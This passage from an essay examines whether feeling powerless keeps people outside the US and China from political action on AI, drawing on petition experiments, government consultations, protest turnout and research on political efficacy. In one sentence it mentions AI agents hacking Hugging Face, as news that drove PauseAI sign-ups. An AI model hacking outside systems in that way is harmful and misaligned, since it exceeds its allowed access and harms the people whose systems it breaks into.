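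Battiston and colleagues report that the fall in willingness to sign came from people who had no clear prior opinion about AI and jobs. Hearing that the future was uncertain or bright may have left these people feeling no urgency to sign. Another possible explanation is that each statement ended with the politician promising to act, so some readers may have felt they could leave the matter to him. But the pessimistic statement also contained a promise and did not reduce willingness to sign.

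About 43% of all participants said they would sign a petition, but only around 3% did so on the website. Researchers who rely on stated intentions can therefore greatly overestimate how many people will act. The link to the petition came at the end of a long survey, which probably reduced the number who signed.

The effects were similar in all three countries. If living far from the AI companies made people feel powerless and kept them from acting, Germans and Italians might have reacted differently from Americans. However, the petitions concerned jobs, robots and AI, which the German and Italian governments can address through their own laws. Germans and Italians might feel much less able to influence the training of a model in California.

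The five AI experiments differ in what they can reveal about powerlessness.

| Experiment | What it measured | Did it measure powerlessness? |
|---|---|---|
| Social Change Lab's trial | Willingness to act, petition signing | Not in its published plan |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Which messages people found most compelling | No |
| Johanna | Views on risk, regulation and a pause, plans to learn more | Partly, because it asked whether regulation would work |
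| *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* | Support for AI research, willingness to raise awareness | No, it asked whether scientists can work together |
| Battiston and colleagues | Policy preferences, petition signing | No, though it asked about trust in institutions |

None of the five is known to have included a question about whether people's own country could influence frontier AI. It is therefore still an inference that people outside the United States and China stay out of AI politics because they doubt their country could have any influence.

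### Who answers when governments ask

Public consultations show what people do when their government invites them to comment. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares three consultations on AI, in the United States, Colombia and Australia.

| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | February to March 2024 | January to February 2024 | June to August 2023 |
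| Subject | AI models with open weights | A roadmap for ethical AI | Safe and responsible AI |
| Responses | 326 | 73 | 510 |
| Responses per million people | About 1 | About 1.4 | About 19 |
| Largest group | Individuals (74%) | Academics (57.5%) | Individuals (36% of published responses) |

Relative to population, Australians responded almost 20 times as often as Americans, even though their government has far less control over AI companies. Colombians also responded slightly more often than Americans. This does not fit the idea that people outside the United States and China are unusually likely to stay silent.

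But the consultations were so different that the numbers are weak evidence of national feelings. Australia's lasted about two months and included a virtual town hall with 345 participants. It also coincided with an official report on Robodebt, a scheme in which the government had unlawfully used automated calculations to demand money from welfare recipients, so Australians had just seen how a badly designed computer system could harm them. The American consultation asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions on a technical subject, which must have put many people off.

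Colombia's consultation was open for just over a week. The science ministry announced it on social media five days before it closed and did not attach the draft under discussion, which at least one respondent had trouble finding. Of the 73 who replied, only one counted as a private individual rather than as a representative of academia, business or another sector. Feeling powerless cannot explain why people who had never heard of the consultation did not take part.

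Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive. A US official said that his agency had "listened to concerns" but did not say which ones. Colombia published its final roadmap six days after the consultation closed, with the same structure as the draft, and claimed that comments had improved it. Australia did better, matching people's concerns to planned measures and explaining how those concerns had led it to set up a temporary group of expert advisers. Because Australia did set up the group, calling it unresponsive seems a bit harsh.

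Aaronson and Moreno cite an OECD survey in which, on average across rich countries, only 32% of people thought their government would be likely to adopt opinions from a public consultation. The question directly measures external efficacy, although it is about politics in general rather than AI.

Governments sometimes respond to public opposition. Britain consulted on a plan to make it easier for AI companies to train models on copyrighted work. The Contentious Politics of AI Network reports that 97% of submissions rejected the plan and that the government later backed down. Artists had an advantage over most people who worry about extinction, because they had unions, famous supporters and money at stake. The British government could also make this decision by itself.

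### Turnout at protests

Protests against frontier AI are still small. In February 2026, Britain's largest AI protest to that date passed the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. Transformer estimates that 300 people attended at its peak, while one of the organisers counted 500 over the day. The previous summer, a protest by PauseAI, a group that wants to halt frontier development, drew only a few dozen. *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI* reports about 60 people at a PauseAI protest against Google DeepMind, which may be the same event.

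The warnings of summer and autumn then brought many new volunteers. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, sign-ups to PauseAI doubled to about 100 a week after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning, when the group also organised protests in Paris, London and Berlin. Coxon's warning was about extinction, the least effective subject in the experiments, yet sign-ups that week were nearly seven times the earlier rate of about 100.

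The two findings can both be true. Experiments measure the average response, but a protest movement needs only a few unusual people. If Coxon's warning left a million readers unmoved and persuaded 600 to volunteer, an experiment with 1,000 participants would almost certainly miss the effect. News also differs from a paragraph in a survey because the people in the news could point to computers that had been hacked and an employee who was resigning.

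Turnout is also poor evidence about powerlessness because people may stay at home if they disagree, work on Saturdays or have never heard of PauseAI. London is also unusual among cities outside the United States because Google DeepMind has its headquarters there. Nairobi has no frontier developer's headquarters for protesters to march past, though they may have more influence as workers. Computer Weekly's *AI enters its ‘grassroots backlash’ era* describes Kenyan data workers, who help to train AI systems, as part of a growing movement.

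People may also act outside politics. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* reports that 42% of 2,055 British adults deliberately limit how much AI they use. Most gave privacy and security as reasons, so limiting use is not simply a protest. But Devlin (2026), who leads the institute behind the survey, writes in *Down with AI doom* that people are increasingly frustrated at having no say in how AI develops. She blames the idea that technology arrives by itself and society has to adapt, which makes people's choices look inevitable.

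A small organised group can achieve more than people might expect from its size. IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* reports that ControlAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, says it has the support of more than 100 British parliamentarians. It gained this support with three full-time staff. British voters who think no politician will listen to warnings about extinction are therefore mistaken, though these politicians have not yet passed a law restraining frontier developers.

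### Does powerlessness cause silence, or silence powerlessness?

Suppose a survey found that Norwegians who felt powerless over AI were half as likely as others to contact a politician about it. The feeling might have kept them from writing. Or they might have written last year, received no reply, and concluded that writing was useless. Something else, such as having little education or time, could also explain both the feeling and the lack of contact.

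There is good evidence that being ignored discourages people. Sjoberg, Mellon and Peixoto (2017) studied almost 400,000 reports on FixMyStreet, a British website where people tell councils about potholes and broken street lights. People whose first report led to a repair were 57% more likely to send a second one. The study was not an experiment, and some councils may serve more active residents, but the pattern fits the idea that people learn from experience whether taking part works.

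The political scientist John Gaventa described a much more extreme case in *Power and Powerlessness* (1980). A London company owned most of the land in an Appalachian valley in the United States. The residents were poor and had many reasons to complain, but they seldom challenged the company. Gaventa argued that they had stopped trying because they had lost so often, not because they were content or apathetic, and that their silence then protected the company from further challenges. People who live far from AI companies have not suffered anything like this, but they too may stop complaining after a few failures.

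Taking part can also make people feel more powerful. *Reciprocal Effects of Participation and Political Efficacy* (Finkel, 1985) followed the same Americans through several elections in the 1970s. Those who voted or campaigned came to have more faith that the government would respond to them. Emma, a 28-year-old bartender who disrupted an AI industry dinner in London, told a reporter in an article carried by Formosa Deportiva that she wanted to show others "they don't have to feel powerless". She had never taken direct action before, and she joined because the summer's events alarmed her, without needing to feel powerful first.

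People who feel powerless can also be right. A Colombian who expected the government to leave its AI roadmap almost unchanged after public comment would have been correct, and could have used the time for something more useful than commenting. Telling that person to be more confident would be bad advice unless the government also changed how it handled comments. But if everyone in Colombia reasoned this way, the ministry would never face enough pressure to change.

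An experiment could separate these explanations by telling some people about a real success. Researchers could randomly assign people within Norway, Kenya and South Korea to read either a mild or a frightening warning about AI, with or without a short report on how Australia's parliament got OpenAI to promise faster notice of break-ins. They would ask participants whether they thought their own country could influence AI companies, then invite them to send a message to a politician. If the report increased both this belief and the number of messages, doubts about their country's influence were probably keeping some people silent. If it increased the belief but not the number of messages, most of those who stayed silent had other reasons.

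Such an experiment would have to be large. If 3% of people act, as in the study by Battiston and colleagues, researchers need about 5,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 4%. With four groups, that is more than 21,000 people in each country, nearly twice as many as Battiston's team surveyed in all three countries combined.
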